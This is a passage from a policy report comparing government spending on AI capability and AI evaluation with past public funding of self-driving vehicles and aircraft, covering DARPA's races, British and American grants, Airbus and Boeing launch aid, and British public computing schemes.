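American support has been more modest. In 2019 the US Department of Transportation awarded about $60 million to eight projects demonstrating automated driving. Recipients had to share safety data with the department, so the grants also paid for some evaluation. NHTSA does its own research on automated driving as part of a wider vehicle safety programme.

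### Aviation

NASA is the main civilian funder of aircraft research in the United States. The House bill for 2027 would cut its aeronautics programme by $85 million, to $850 million, according to *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward with Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*. That implies a 2026 budget of $935 million, which is less than 4 percent of NASA's total. Most of the rest goes to space.

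The FAA's Aviation Safety office is larger, with about $1.7 billion set aside for it in the fiscal 2024 appropriations law. Certifying new aircraft designs is only a minor part of its work, which also includes inspecting airlines and licensing pilots and mechanics. The office both writes standards and checks that companies meet them, so its budget doesn't separate the two.

EASA, its European counterpart, gets most of its income from fees it charges the companies whose products it examines, and a smaller share from the EU budget.

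### The three fields side by side

| Field, place and period | Capability | Evaluation | Standards | Source | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, UK, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £1.76bn to £3.36bn, including some skills and safety work | £240m | No separate figure | DSIT; Civil Service World; UK government | Defence; AI within UKRI's other budgets |
| AI, US, fiscal 2027 request | $655m | $28m | $45m for NIST's other AI work, which also covers measurement | House Science Committee; Gates and Szakal | Defence; Department of Energy; the $5bn pledge |
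| AI, Canada, announced 2024 | C$2.3bn | C$50m | C$5.1m | Hemmadi | Provinces; earlier programmes; later budgets |
| AI, EU, announced 2023 and 2025 | €20bn | About €220m, including partners' money | No separate figure | European Commission | National budgets; EU research grants |
| Self-driving vehicles, UK, 2014 to 2018 | £226.6m, including industry money | £151.4m | No separate figure | UK government | Later rounds; officials' time |
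| Self-driving vehicles, US, 2019 | $60m, including some data collection | No separate figure | No separate figure | US Department of Transportation | NHTSA's research; military prizes |
| Aviation, US, fiscal 2026 (NASA) and 2024 (FAA) | $935m | About $1.7bn, including standards | Included under evaluation | *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward with Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*; 2024 appropriations law | Defence; work by manufacturers' staff |

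Each row uses a single currency, so the ratios don't depend on exchange rates. AI capability gets 7 to 14 times as much money as AI evaluation in Britain, 23 times as much in the American request, 46 times in Canada and about 90 times in the EU. The ratio is only 1.5 for British self-driving vehicles. In American aviation, the regulator gets nearly twice as much as NASA's aeronautics programme.

The cost of computing power explains much of the gap in AI spending. A government that wants its own supercomputers has to buy thousands of expensive chips, and one purchase can exceed decades of a testing institute's budget. At £60 million a year, AISI would take more than eight years to spend what Sovereign AI may invest. The EU's ratio is so high partly because its capability figure covers planned spending on whole data centres, whereas the British and American figures include a lot of ordinary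 research.

The low ratio for British vehicles depends on counting testbeds as evaluation. Test tracks help developers improve performance as well as safety, and the brochure promotes the testbeds as a place to take ideas "from concept to development". Counting them as capability funding would cut evaluation's share of the £378 million from 40 percent to less than 5 percent. The ratio depends more on classification than any other figure in the table.

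The brochure's timeline still shows that the first £60 million went to trials and research, and that testbeds came three years after the first trials. In 2017, though, testbeds received more money than research. This shift roughly fits the argument about young technologies, since testing matters more as vehicles get closer to public roads.

Aviation looks different mainly because it is old. Thousands of airliners are already in service, and a regulator has to keep checking airlines, mechanics and pilots even when nobody is designing a new aircraft. Commercial manufacturers also pay for much of their own development. Counting only the FAA's spending on new designs could easily reverse the comparison. If that spending were a fifth of the agency's Aviation Safety budget, a fraction invented for illustration, it would come to $340 million, and NASA's aeronautics programme would be almost three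 times as large.

### Why the totals mislead

Governments don't always spend the money they announce. Early in 2024 the British government promised £1.7 billion for new supercomputers, as Hemmadi noted. A new government took office that July, shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects within weeks and revived the largest of them a year later. Canada's C$5.1 million was meant for enforcing a proposed law, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. Even firm plans can change, and DSIT warns that it may move money between years and programmes and that its spending may not match its published figures.

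American budgets have an extra step, because Congress first *authorises* a programme, setting out how much it may receive, and then has to *appropriate* the money in a separate law. A bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would authorise $20 million a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* described an earlier draft with $100 million a year for three years. Both figures are proposed authorisations, so neither belongs in a comparison of budgets yet. Authorised amounts can be far higher than budget requests. An earlier law authorised $18.9 billion for the NSF for 2027, but the White House requested $4.0 billion.

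White House requests are also unreliable guides to what Congress will fund. The request for 2026 would have cut science agencies deeply, and Congress mostly refused. The Senate bill for 2027 gives the NSF $8.8 billion, more than twice the request. The $28 million for the testing centre is part of the same set of proposals, and Congress might provide more or less.

Earmarks, the local projects that members of Congress add to an agency's budget, also distort the totals. NIST's 2027 request is 54 percent below its 2026 budget, but the 2026 total includes $663 million of one-off earmarks, many of them for outside organisations. Excluding those earmarks, the cut is 28 percent.

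Multi-year and annual sums often appear next to each other without a label. AISI's £240 million covers four years, so comparing it directly with the American centre's annual $10 million, a ratio of 24 to 1, overstates the gap. The annual figures are £60 million for AISI and about $15 million for the American centre, counting the American loan. AISI's figure is more than four times as large, since a pound is worth more than a dollar.

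Industry match-funding can make a programme look larger than the amount of new work it funds. Suppose a government offers a carmaker £10 million on condition that it contributes £10 million itself. Ministers can announce a £20 million programme. But if the carmaker had already planned to spend £10 million on the same work, its contribution adds nothing, and the government may simply have doubled its budget. The £440 million in the British brochure is a joint total of this kind. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research funding draws in £2 of private research spending on average, but that average covers all research and doesn't show how much new work carmakers did.

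Military spending may be the biggest omission. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts and might eventually pay $91.8 billion, the contracts' potential value. The Defense Department accounted for almost 99 percent of that potential value. Quoting the potential value would make the market look nearly 13 times as large as the money committed so far.

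Even the smaller figure is much larger than the testing centre's budget. These contracts buy AI products and services for the government's own use, and some may pay for testing. They still give companies revenue and a reason to build better systems, so leaving them out understates the American government's interest in capability. The search also misses contracts that pay for AI but don't include the term.

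Much aviation safety work never appears in a public budget. When EASA charges a manufacturer for examining an engine, taxpayers may pay very little, but the examination takes just as many hours. Delegated certification, in which a regulator assigns approval work to a manufacturer's own employees, is even less visible in public spending because the company pays their salaries. A country that relies on fees and delegation would appear to spend almost nothing on evaluation, even though its engineers did a great deal of it. The table omits AI companies' internal safety testing for the same reason, although no regulator has assigned that work.

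### What the shares can tell

An activity may receive a small share of the money because it is cheap rather than because it is neglected. Writing a standard requires staff and meetings, so it would cost far less than a supercomputer even in a country that took standards very seriously. The British timeline includes a code of practice for testing vehicles, a set of cyber security principles and a three-year legal review, but gives no sum of money for any of them. A queue of products waiting for approval, or tests that an agency wanted to run but couldn't afford, would be better evidence of underfunding.

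Shares of public money also leave out private spending. Denford and colleagues cite a projection that worldwide spending on AI will reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, so a £2 billion plan probably changes the overall pace of progress very little. Independent testing has far fewer funders, so £60 million a year may be a large share of what is spent on it.

In this report's earlier invented example of a crowded market, 20 percent of capability funding and 80 percent of evaluation funding paid for new work. On those assumptions, Britain's 14-to-1 ratio shrinks to 3.5 to 1 in new work, and the 7-to-1 ratio to less than 2 to 1. The headline ratio therefore probably overstates how far public money shifts the field towards capability, at least for general AI research, though it may not do so for a British start-up that can't find investors.

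Changes within one country's budget are more reliable than comparisons between countries, because the definitions mostly stay the same. By that measure, Britain and the United States were moving in opposite directions. Britain planned to hold AISI's budget flat while general research budgets grew. The White House proposed to more than double the testing centre's budget and to cut the NSF's AI research below its 2025 level, although the $5 billion pledge may reverse that cut. The White House justified the larger testing budget partly as a way to gain "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", so a rising share for evaluation doesn't necessarily mean that a government has become more worried about safety.

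The shares also don't include a breakdown of which companies benefit. Denford and colleagues found that large, established vendors had come to dominate federal AI contracts by value, even though 87 percent of the firms involved held only one or two. Britain's budget would list the same £500 million for national champions whether the money went to a company that investors had ignored or to one they were already competing to fund.

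## Prizes, grants and launch aid for vehicle and aircraft makers

Governments have paid for better vehicles and aircraft in three main ways. A prize pays whoever succeeds. A grant covers part of a project's cost, whether or not the project succeeds. Launch aid is money that the company repays only if the aircraft sells well. The choice determines who bears the risk of failure and affects which companies take part.

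### The DARPA races

DARPA tried a prize because its usual contracts were producing only slow progress. A defence law for 2001 had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA held briefings to find companies that could build such vehicles, but the same few contractors kept turning up, according to Schroeder's thesis *Prizes as a Means to Foster Innovation*, which draws on interviews with staff who ran the prize races.

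Schroeder compares DARPA's choice with a 1983 model by the economist Brian Wright. In the model, contracts work best for routine research that many suppliers can do. Prizes work best when success is neither likely nor hopeless and when extra money produces little extra research. DARPA expected that last condition not to hold, because it thought there were many more capable people whom its contracts weren't reaching.

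The first race, in March 2004, offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), federal agencies could not join a team, federal employees could take part only in their own time, and neither teams nor sponsors could spend federal money on an entry. DARPA screened the applicants mainly by their technical papers.

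Of 106 applicants, 15 qualified. The best vehicle, from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, went 7.4 miles before it ran onto a bank of earth. Another stopped at a rock the size of a football, and a third drove through a fence and couldn't get back. Nobody won the prize, but a DARPA official estimated to Schroeder that staging the race still cost about $12 million, so not paying the prize saved the government very little.

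DARPA ran the race again in October 2005, doubled the prize and changed how it chose the finalists. The technical papers had been a poor guide because some teams brought a different vehicle from the one they had described. This time DARPA also asked for videos and sent staff to watch the vehicles drive, and the scores from both predicted performance in the race. Teams learned the exact route only two hours before the start, so their vehicles had to handle unfamiliar desert.

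Of the 195 applicants to DARPA's second desert race, 23 started, and all but one of those got further than the best vehicle of 2004. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Reusing much of the equipment from the first race helped make the second one cheaper, and the two races together cost about $22 million.

For the third race, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, DARPA dropped its strictest rule and made the competition partly a grant programme. It paid 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, based on their proposals, and offered prizes of $2 million, $1 million and $500,000. Vehicles had six hours to cover about 60 miles of streets on a closed air base, among other traffic and under California's driving rules. Six of the 11 finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon beat Stanford. The cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed. Because judges penalised traffic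 violations, this race rewarded safe driving more than the desert races had, though the teams were still competing mainly to show that a car could complete the course at all.

### Where the people and the technology went

In 2009 Google started a self-driving car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. It hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team, and Anthony Levandowski, whose Berkeley team built a self-balancing motorcycle for the 2004 race but withdrew before the start. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Cars without drivers now carry passengers in cities including Phoenix, Los Angeles and Atlanta, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

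Some of the hardware took the same path. A small Californian entrant, Team DAD, built a rotating sensor that measures distances with 64 lasers. In 2006 DARPA noted that the team was looking for military customers. The inventor's company, Velodyne, later sold the sensor to most of the teams that finished in 2007, and then to Google.

The armed forces got much less. Oshkosh, an established maker of military trucks, moved technology from its desert entry into an army supply vehicle and demonstrated it within four months. But DARPA had also expected the technology to go into Future Combat Systems, a large army modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Soldiers were still driving the army's combat vehicles when the 2015 deadline passed. In a later account, *Grand Challenge*, DARPA instead claims credit for a "mindset and research community" that made fleets of autonomous cars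 almost inevitable.

Some of this might have happened without the races. In 2004 DARPA thought it "doubtful there would be much progress" without either the race or a substantial new investment, but it was planning another race at the time. Thrun and Urmson were already working on robots, so the races didn't create their careers. The races probably did bring the work forward by some years, and they helped Google identify whom to hire. That looks like a large effect for $22 million, although there is no comparison group to measure it against.

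The races did little for established firms. The 2005 prize went to a university team, and carmakers such as Volkswagen and General Motors took part as sponsors, spending their own money. When a prize is for something nobody has done, an established firm can't easily collect it for work it has already finished. The races also did little for safety, and DARPA acknowledged in 2006 that a vehicle able to drive safely in all environments "remains a challenge".

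### Britain's shared-cost grants

The UK has funded the same technology through the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), a joint unit of its transport and business ministries, set up in 2015. Groups of companies, universities and councils propose a project, and the government pays part of the cost. By 2018 CCAV had supported more than 70 projects with over 200 partners, according to CCAV's *UK Connected & Autonomous Vehicle Research & Development Projects 2018* (2018).

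Ministers usually describe this as matched funding, which suggests equal shares. For most of the projects the government has paid nearer two-thirds.

| Scheme | Public money | Industry money | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving projects to 2018 | £120m | £68m | 64% |
| HumanDrive, as proposed in 2017 | £8.8m | £4.7m | 65% |
| Supply chain projects, 2023 | £18.5m | £10.0m | 65% |
| Deployment projects, 2023 | Up to £41.5m | About £39.5m | About 51% |
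| Low-carbon propulsion, 2013 to 2022 | £608m | About £690m | 47% |

Nissan was the largest single recipient of public money in HumanDrive, a project to make an automated car drive more like a person. *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles 2 Stream 1 CRD Competition Results*, published by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, lists a proposed grant to Nissan of £3.4 million towards £6.9 million of work. Large companies could claim half their costs, while universities and a public research centre could claim all of theirs. The universities of Leeds and Cranfield and the research centre shared £4.0 million.

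The university money very probably paid for new work, because universities have few other ways to fund a fleet of test cars. Nissan spends billions of pounds a year on research and was already developing automated driving. Its grant may have changed where it did some of that research, but not how much it did. In 2023 the government gave £2.3 million, the largest of 13 grants in that round, to a new Nissan-led project that built on the company's earlier ones (UK government's *Make it British*).

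Some newcomers did well out of the programme and others disappeared. UKRI lists three projects from a round meant to show automated vehicles working in realistic conditions:

- Oxbotica, a company founded by Oxford University researchers, led DRIVEN, which had a grant of £8.6 million to run vehicles between London and Oxford. It is now called Oxa and raised $140 million from investors in 2023.
- FiveAI, a start-up, led StreetWise, which had £12.8 million to develop a replacement for the urban commuter car. It later gave up on running its own service, and the German supplier Bosch bought it in 2022.
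- Arrival, an electric van maker, led RoboPilot. Its UK business went into administration in 2024.

Failures aren't evidence against the grants, because public money is partly meant to back companies that might fail. If every recipient prospered, one would suspect the government of picking firms that didn't need the money. That suspicion applies more to Wayve, a London company that had raised $200 million in 2022, before it and the University of Warwick won a £1.9 million grant. Wayve later raised a further $1.05 billion, according to CCAV's website. The grant was far too small to affect whether Wayve survived.

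But the money may have affected what Wayve worked on. It was for safety methods, tools and datasets that the whole self-driving industry could use, and a company racing to release a product has little reason to make those for its rivals. The 2023 round contained more of this kind of work than CCAV's early trials did. Four of its 13 projects were mainly about testing and safety assurance, and they received £7.4 million, or 40 percent of the grants. Most of the rest paid for sensors, steering systems and vehicles. The government's announcement described all 13 projects as improving safety and security, though that is a stretch for an automated cargo trolley for airports.

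CCAV was also paying for commercial services through a competition. Innovate UK raised the competition's funding cap after talking to groups preparing to apply, according to its *Commercialising Connected and Automated Mobility* (2022). This may have been a sensible response to rising costs, but it also let likely recipients influence how much they could receive. Zenzic, which promotes the industry for the government, counted six winning projects with £81 million of joint funding. One supported a self-driving bus near Edinburgh, which the operator Stagecoach withdrew in February 2025 because too few people were using it.

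#### What the official evaluations found

There is no official estimate yet of how much these grants achieved that would not have happened without them. The closest is a study of transport innovation programmes between 2022 and 2025, which the Department for Transport's *Evaluation Programme 2026* (2026) lists as due in 2027. It will use monitoring data, surveys of recipients, and interviews with recipients and others in the industry. Recipients have an interest in saying the money mattered, and the plan mentions no comparison with rejected applicants. The government has meanwhile committed £150 million to a successor programme that runs until 2030 (Computer Weekly's *UK government accelerates autonomous vehicle development funding*).

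A better-studied British programme, run through the Advanced Propulsion Centre (APC), funds electric motors, batteries and other low-carbon propulsion. Many of its recipients are carmakers and suppliers like those CCAV funds. The Department for Business and Trade's *APC Impact Evaluation Final Report* (2026) estimates that 67 percent of the research spending the programme supported would not have gone ahead without the grants, and that recipients raised their research spending by 7 percent. Several rejected applicants went ahead anyway, usually with a smaller project and a longer timetable. The methods included statistical comparisons of firms' spending, so the evaluation doesn't depend only on what recipients said.

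There are two reasons not to apply the 67 percent to self-driving cars. First, the evaluators found that companies took on the projects mostly because of tighter emissions laws, demand for electric cars and foreign competition, which would have pushed them to do something even without a grant. Second, part of the benefit came from persuading multinational companies to do research in Britain rather than in another country. A finance minister can fairly count that research as additional, but designing a braking system in Britain rather than Germany doesn't make it safer. The share of research that was new to the world was therefore probably smaller than 67 percent, perhaps much smaller.

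A survey of car industry executives in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States is reason for similar caution. Executives whose companies had already invested in the UK did not rate government funding as a key reason, but it was among the top three things respondents said would encourage future investment (UK government's *International Perceptions of the UK's Connected and Automated Mobility Sector* (2021)). The researchers suggested that past investors may undervalue the help they got. It is at least as likely that companies ask for subsidies whenever a government asks what would encourage them to invest.

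### The American demonstration grants

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) chose eight projects from 73 applications for its $60 million automated driving demonstration programme of 2019 (Eno Center for Transportation's *USDOT Announces Recipients of $60M in ADS Grants*). Each award was around $7.5 million. Universities, state and local transport agencies and the city of Detroit led the projects. Companies could join as partners, but none led a project. The programme didn't require applicants to contribute their own money, according to HigherGov's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Grants* (2018).

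The projects suited recipients with a public purpose. Detroit planned a shuttle for older and disabled residents, and Virginia Tech planned to send an automated truck from San Francisco to New York with 17 partners, including six state transport departments. USDOT's *ADS Demonstration Grants* lists the programme's aims as testing safe integration on public roads, sharing data and encouraging collaboration. Recipients had to share their data with the department and the public in near real time (USDOT). Britain's published project summaries mention no such general rule.

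These grants probably paid mostly for work that would not have happened otherwise. A city has no commercial reason to test a shuttle for disabled passengers, and Waymo, which raised $2.25 billion from investors in 2020, did not need $7.5 million. The programme also avoided subsidising incumbents, because any money companies received came through a public body with its own aims. Researchers could use the 65 rejected applicants as a comparison group to check how many projects went ahead without a grant.

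The grants' effect on safety depended on someone using the data, and one aim was to inform federal rules for automated vehicles. According to the Congressional Research Service, by March 2026 the road safety regulator had finalised one such rule, on protecting occupants in a crash, and was still considering comments on a general safety framework it had first raised in 2020. The grants paid for evidence faster than the regulator turned it into requirements. In 2026 Congress also took back about $205 million of unspent money from a separate grant programme that had supported some automated vehicles.

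### Small firms and large ones

The best causal evidence on business subsidies comes from outside these two industries, and it suggests that the recipient's size matters a great deal.

Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small technology companies. Officials ranked applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. Howell compared companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost. A first-stage award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from roughly 10 percent to 19 percent. It also increased patents and revenue. The effects were larger for companies that had more trouble raising money.

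Howell's evidence suggests that the award helped companies attract investment by paying for prototypes, which let them show investors that the technology worked. There was less support for the idea that investors took the award itself as a sign of a good company. Larger second-stage grants of up to $1 million did much less, probably because companies with good prospects had often found private money by then. A government that wants new work might therefore do better with many small early awards than with a few big late ones.

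Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, studied British investment grants for manufacturers in poorer areas. Governments aim these grants at places in trouble, so a simple comparison would make them look useless. The economists avoided this problem by using a change in the European Union's formula for aid, which made some areas eligible for more and others for less, regardless of what had happened locally.

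Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10 percent. The whole effect came from small firms. Large firms took the money but didn't expand, a nearly textbook case of subsidizing incumbents. Small firms probably had projects they couldn't finance, whereas large ones could have borrowed for anything worth doing. The grants had no detectable effect on productivity at firms of any size.

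Neither study measured safety. They also provide little evidence about industries in which only very large companies can make the product, because a manufacturer with a few hundred workers counts as large in the British data. Still, given their findings, a government that pays Nissan or Boeing to do research should have a specific reason to think the company would not do it otherwise.

The propulsion grants show that such reasons sometimes exist. They went to large manufacturers as well as small suppliers, and the evaluators still found a substantial effect. One difference is that those grants paid for named research projects that government had assessed against competing bids, while the regional grants paid for factories and jobs that a large company could more easily have been planning anyway.

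### Airbus, Boeing and the World Trade Organization

Airbus began in 1970 as a European attempt to enter a market dominated by American companies, and European governments supported it with launch aid. Suppose a government lends €1 billion in launch aid to develop an aircraft and collects €2 million for each one delivered. It recovers its money after 500 deliveries and has collected twice what it lent after 1,000. If the maker stops at 250, the government loses half its money. A bank would charge a high interest rate for that risk, and the subsidy is the difference between that rate and the lower one the government charges.

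Boeing never had loans of this kind, but it did get tax breaks from the federal government and from states that wanted its factories. It also got research contracts from NASA and the Defense Department, some of which helped it build better airliners. In 1992 the United States and Europe agreed to limit both launch aid and the kinds of help Boeing received, and capped launch aid at a third of the cost of developing an aircraft. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004 and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the EU responded with complaints of its own.

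In the case against Airbus (DS316), a WTO panel found in 2010 that the launch aid for every Airbus model from the A300 to the A380 was a subsidy that had caused Boeing to lose sales. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld most of this in 2011 but rejected the panel's finding that some of the A380 loans were export subsidies, which are banned outright. The US government put the subsidised financing at $18 billion, including $15 billion of launch aid. Those figures are mostly the amounts lent. The benefit to Airbus was the difference between the interest it paid and what a commercial lender would have charged.

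In the case against Boeing, DS353, a panel found in 2011 that the company had received at least $5.3 billion in subsidies between 1989 and 2006. The EU had claimed about $19 billion. About half of the panel's total, $2.6 billion, was for NASA research. The rest was defence research, export tax breaks, and help from states and cities. In 2012 the Appellate Body largely agreed with the panel that the research money had given Boeing technology for its 787 airliner sooner than it could have developed it alone, and that Airbus lost sales as a result.

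Both sides then changed some of their subsidies, but the WTO ruled that neither had done enough. Its arbitrators allowed the United States to put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European trade a year from 2019, and the EU to put them on $4.0 billion of American trade a year from 2020. These amounts are estimates of the yearly harm to the other side's sales, so they can't be added to the subsidy totals. The tariffs fell on Scotch whisky, cheese, tractors and other goods whose makers had no part in the dispute. In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years. They agreed to lend to aircraft makers only on market terms, to award research funding openly and, as far as the law allowed, to publish the results of research paid for entirely by government.

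#### Judging the aid

The WTO cases are an unusual source of evidence on additionality, because a subsidy harms a competitor only if it changes what the recipient does. The Appellate Body accepted that Airbus could not have launched all its aircraft at the time and in the form it did without the loans. In arguing for that conclusion, the United States was in effect arguing that launch aid worked. The finding on NASA's research is similar, except that the money only gave Boeing the technology sooner than it would otherwise have had it.

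The case for launch aid weakened as Airbus grew. In the 1970s it was a new entrant with no record, and private lenders were unlikely to finance a whole family of airliners. By 2003 it was delivering more airliners than Boeing, but governments lent to it again for the A350. In 2020, under pressure from the tariffs, Airbus agreed to pay market interest rates on its French and Spanish loans for that aircraft. A company that can give up a subsidy when asked probably no longer needs it. The aid had helped create a competitor, but by then it was largely a subsidy for an established company.

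Boeing's state tax breaks look worse. In 2013 Washington State extended its tax cuts for aircraft makers to 2040, at an estimated cost of $8.7 billion, to get Boeing to build the 777X there. The law tied the money to where Boeing assembled the aircraft but didn't require the company to keep a given number of jobs, and its employment in the state fell by thousands over the next few years. The state cancelled the main tax cut in 2020 to try to comply with the WTO ruling. This kind of tax cut pays for location rather than technology, so it does little for safety or capability.

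None of this aid depended on safety, because both governments left that to certification. Some of it probably made flying safer anyway. The A320, which governments supported with launch aid, was the first airliner with digital controls that stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft in normal operation. Airbus's own accident statistics show fewer crashes from loss of control among airliners with this protection. The protection doesn't account for the whole difference, since newer aircraft also have better engines and warning systems, and their pilots train in better simulators. But the A320 is still an example of capability funding that brought a safer design into service.

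#### The X-66

NASA tried a more cautious arrangement in 2023, when it chose Boeing to build an experimental aircraft, the X-66. They planned to fit an old MD-90 airliner with very long, thin wings held up by diagonal struts, and test whether the design and other improvements could cut fuel use by up to 30 percent. NASA promised $425 million over seven years, and Boeing and its partners promised about $725 million. The public share was 37 percent, much less than in the British vehicle grants.

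A high private contribution is usually a good sign, because a company is unlikely to spend $725 million on something it thinks worthless. It also gives the company a say in whether the project continues. In April 2025 NASA and Boeing paused work on the aircraft to concentrate on ground tests of the thin wing. The public had paid for a flight demonstration but could now expect a smaller study of one component.

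NASA's grant to Boeing supported a capability project with very little safety work. Much of that work might not have happened without the grant, because airlines won't order a strange-looking aircraft that nobody has flown, and Boeing had put off designing a new aircraft for years. The project's pause suggests that the grant was too small to change Boeing's priorities. If NASA had paid for everything, it could have insisted on a flight, but it would also have been paying for research that Boeing stood to profit from.

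### The defence of aid to large firms

Developing an airliner costs more than $10 billion and takes most of a decade, so no start-up could have used Airbus's launch aid to do what Airbus did. Supporters of aid to large companies therefore argue that evidence from small firms doesn't apply to aircraft. But this means only that a large firm has to do the work. Whether the firm also needs public money depends on what it can borrow, which changes over time, as it did for Airbus.

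They also argue that one failed aircraft can ruin its maker, so shareholders may refuse a gamble that would be worthwhile for society. Launch aid suits this problem because the maker repays most when the aircraft sells well. The British government made a profit on the £250 million it lent for the A320, which became one of the best-selling airliners ever. But Airbus sold only about 250 A380s, far fewer than it had forecast. When it announced the end of production in 2019, roughly €600 million of a €942 million German loan was still unpaid.

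So taxpayers did share the risk, but the project they helped fund was a bad decision. Airbus wanted to build a very large aircraft for commercial reasons and misjudged how many airlines wanted one. When a company has to raise all the money privately, its lenders also assess the plan. Governments with factories to protect are less likely to advise against it, a drawback of launch aid that the repayment figures don't show.

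The best case for the aid is that it gave Boeing a serious competitor. Irwin and Pavcnik (2004), in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited*, used estimates of how airlines choose between wide-body aircraft to study the 1992 agreement limiting subsidies. Prices rose by about 3.7 percent after the agreement, consistent with a 5 percent rise in the makers' costs. Subsidies had therefore been making aircraft somewhat cheaper for airlines everywhere, including American ones. European and American taxpayers funded that gain for customers, so it doesn't show that the two sides came out ahead overall.

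A subsidised firm can also drive unsubsidised competitors out of the market. McDonnell Douglas, the other big American maker, lost ground to Airbus through the 1980s and merged with Boeing in 1997. European funding reduced the number of makers from several to two, although only one might have remained without Airbus.

Having a second aircraft maker has both helped and hurt safety. When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in 2019, airlines that flew the A320 could keep flying. But Boeing had hurried to offer the MAX because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient A320. Governments that pay to create a competitor are also paying to make both companies work faster, so they need a certification system that can keep up.

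## Public computing power and investment in AI companies

In addition to money, AI companies and researchers need computing power, which governments have started to supply directly. Governments build supercomputers and give away time on them, pay small firms' cloud bills, promise to buy equipment that nobody has built yet, and buy shares in AI companies. The cash often goes to a different company from the one the programme is meant to help.

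### Following the money

Britain's main public computing scheme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers that approved researchers and companies can use for free. Money passes from the Treasury through the science ministry and UKRI to the universities of Bristol and Cambridge, which run the machines in partnership with hardware companies. The OECD's database of AI policies lists 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol's Isambard-AI, supplied by the computer maker HPE, and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge's Dawn. It gives the government's commitment to the two as over £350 million by 2030.

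Users receive computing time, measured in GPU hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip used to train and run AI models, and a GPU hour is one GPU running for an hour. If Isambard-AI ran nonstop, it could supply about 48 million GPU hours a year. At an illustrative price of £2 per GPU hour, a million GPU hours would be worth £2 million.

A government can give companies vouchers for computing time instead of building its own facilities. In July 2026 the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in credits with approved cloud providers. It planned to choose about 20 projects, at a total cost of up to £8 million. The money goes to the cloud providers and the government owns nothing afterwards, but it avoids waiting years for a building and being left with outdated chips.

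Guaranteed demand helps a supplier to borrow. Suppose a developer wants to build a £1 billion data centre, but lenders doubt that it will find customers. If the government agrees to rent a fifth of the centre for ten years, the developer can show the lenders that contract. Taxpayers pay nothing until the centre opens, but they have to keep paying even if computing power becomes much cheaper. Britain has made a promise of this kind for chips. According to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), the £750 million budget for a new AI supercomputer includes £150 million set aside in advance for novel chips from start-ups and British firms.

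The fourth method is to buy shares in AI companies, which makes taxpayers part-owners. The British government does this through Sovereign AI, a £500 million venture fund that received another £140 million in the autumn Budget, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). The fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company but does not disclose the exact amounts, as DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* explains. A start-up that trains large models will spend much of the money on computing, so some of it probably goes to chip makers and cloud companies.

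A government can also convert a grant into a purchase of shares. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded but not yet paid. Taxpayers got a better deal than under the original grants, but Intel received little or no money that it wasn't already expecting.

### Who gets time on the British machines

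Small projects can get computing time quickly, while large ones have to compete for it. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes the three general routes for applying. Sovereign AI and AISI have their own shares of the machines.

| Route | Most a project can get | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 GPU hours | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations |
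| Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU hours | Small and medium-sized companies |
| AI Open Access | 1.4 million GPU hours | Anyone working in the government's priority areas for AI in science |
| Sovereign AI | 1 million GPU hours | Start-ups that the fund considers strategically important |
| AISI | AISI decides | AISI's own work |

AI safety helped justify the scheme at the start. The government tripled the budget for AIRR's first phase to £300 million on the opening day of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*). A few months later, Hemmadi wrote that Britain's planned supercomputers were for scientists in "AI safety, biotech and other fields".

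Safety is much less prominent in the allocation rules. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* prioritised fundamental AI research, biology, new materials, and defence and national security. Its *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. That call prioritised fusion energy, medical research, quantum technology, materials, engineering biology and AI for scientific discovery. A safety project might fit under AI for scientific discovery but would get no preference. Assessors ask how applicants will handle ethical questions, but a drug company can satisfy that requirement without doing any safety research.

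The government could choose to give safety work priority. In an earlier call for projects to use 2 million GPU hours, UKRI was particularly keen to hear from those that served the government's five missions, such as clean energy and a better health service.

AISI is the exception, because DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees it "dedicated compute access" for evaluating models and studying the risks from the most advanced ones. AISI therefore doesn't have to compete with fusion researchers every time it wants to run a test. But the guarantee doesn't specify a number of GPU hours, so a later government could cut the amount without breaking it. It also doesn't cover safety researchers in universities, who have to use the general routes.

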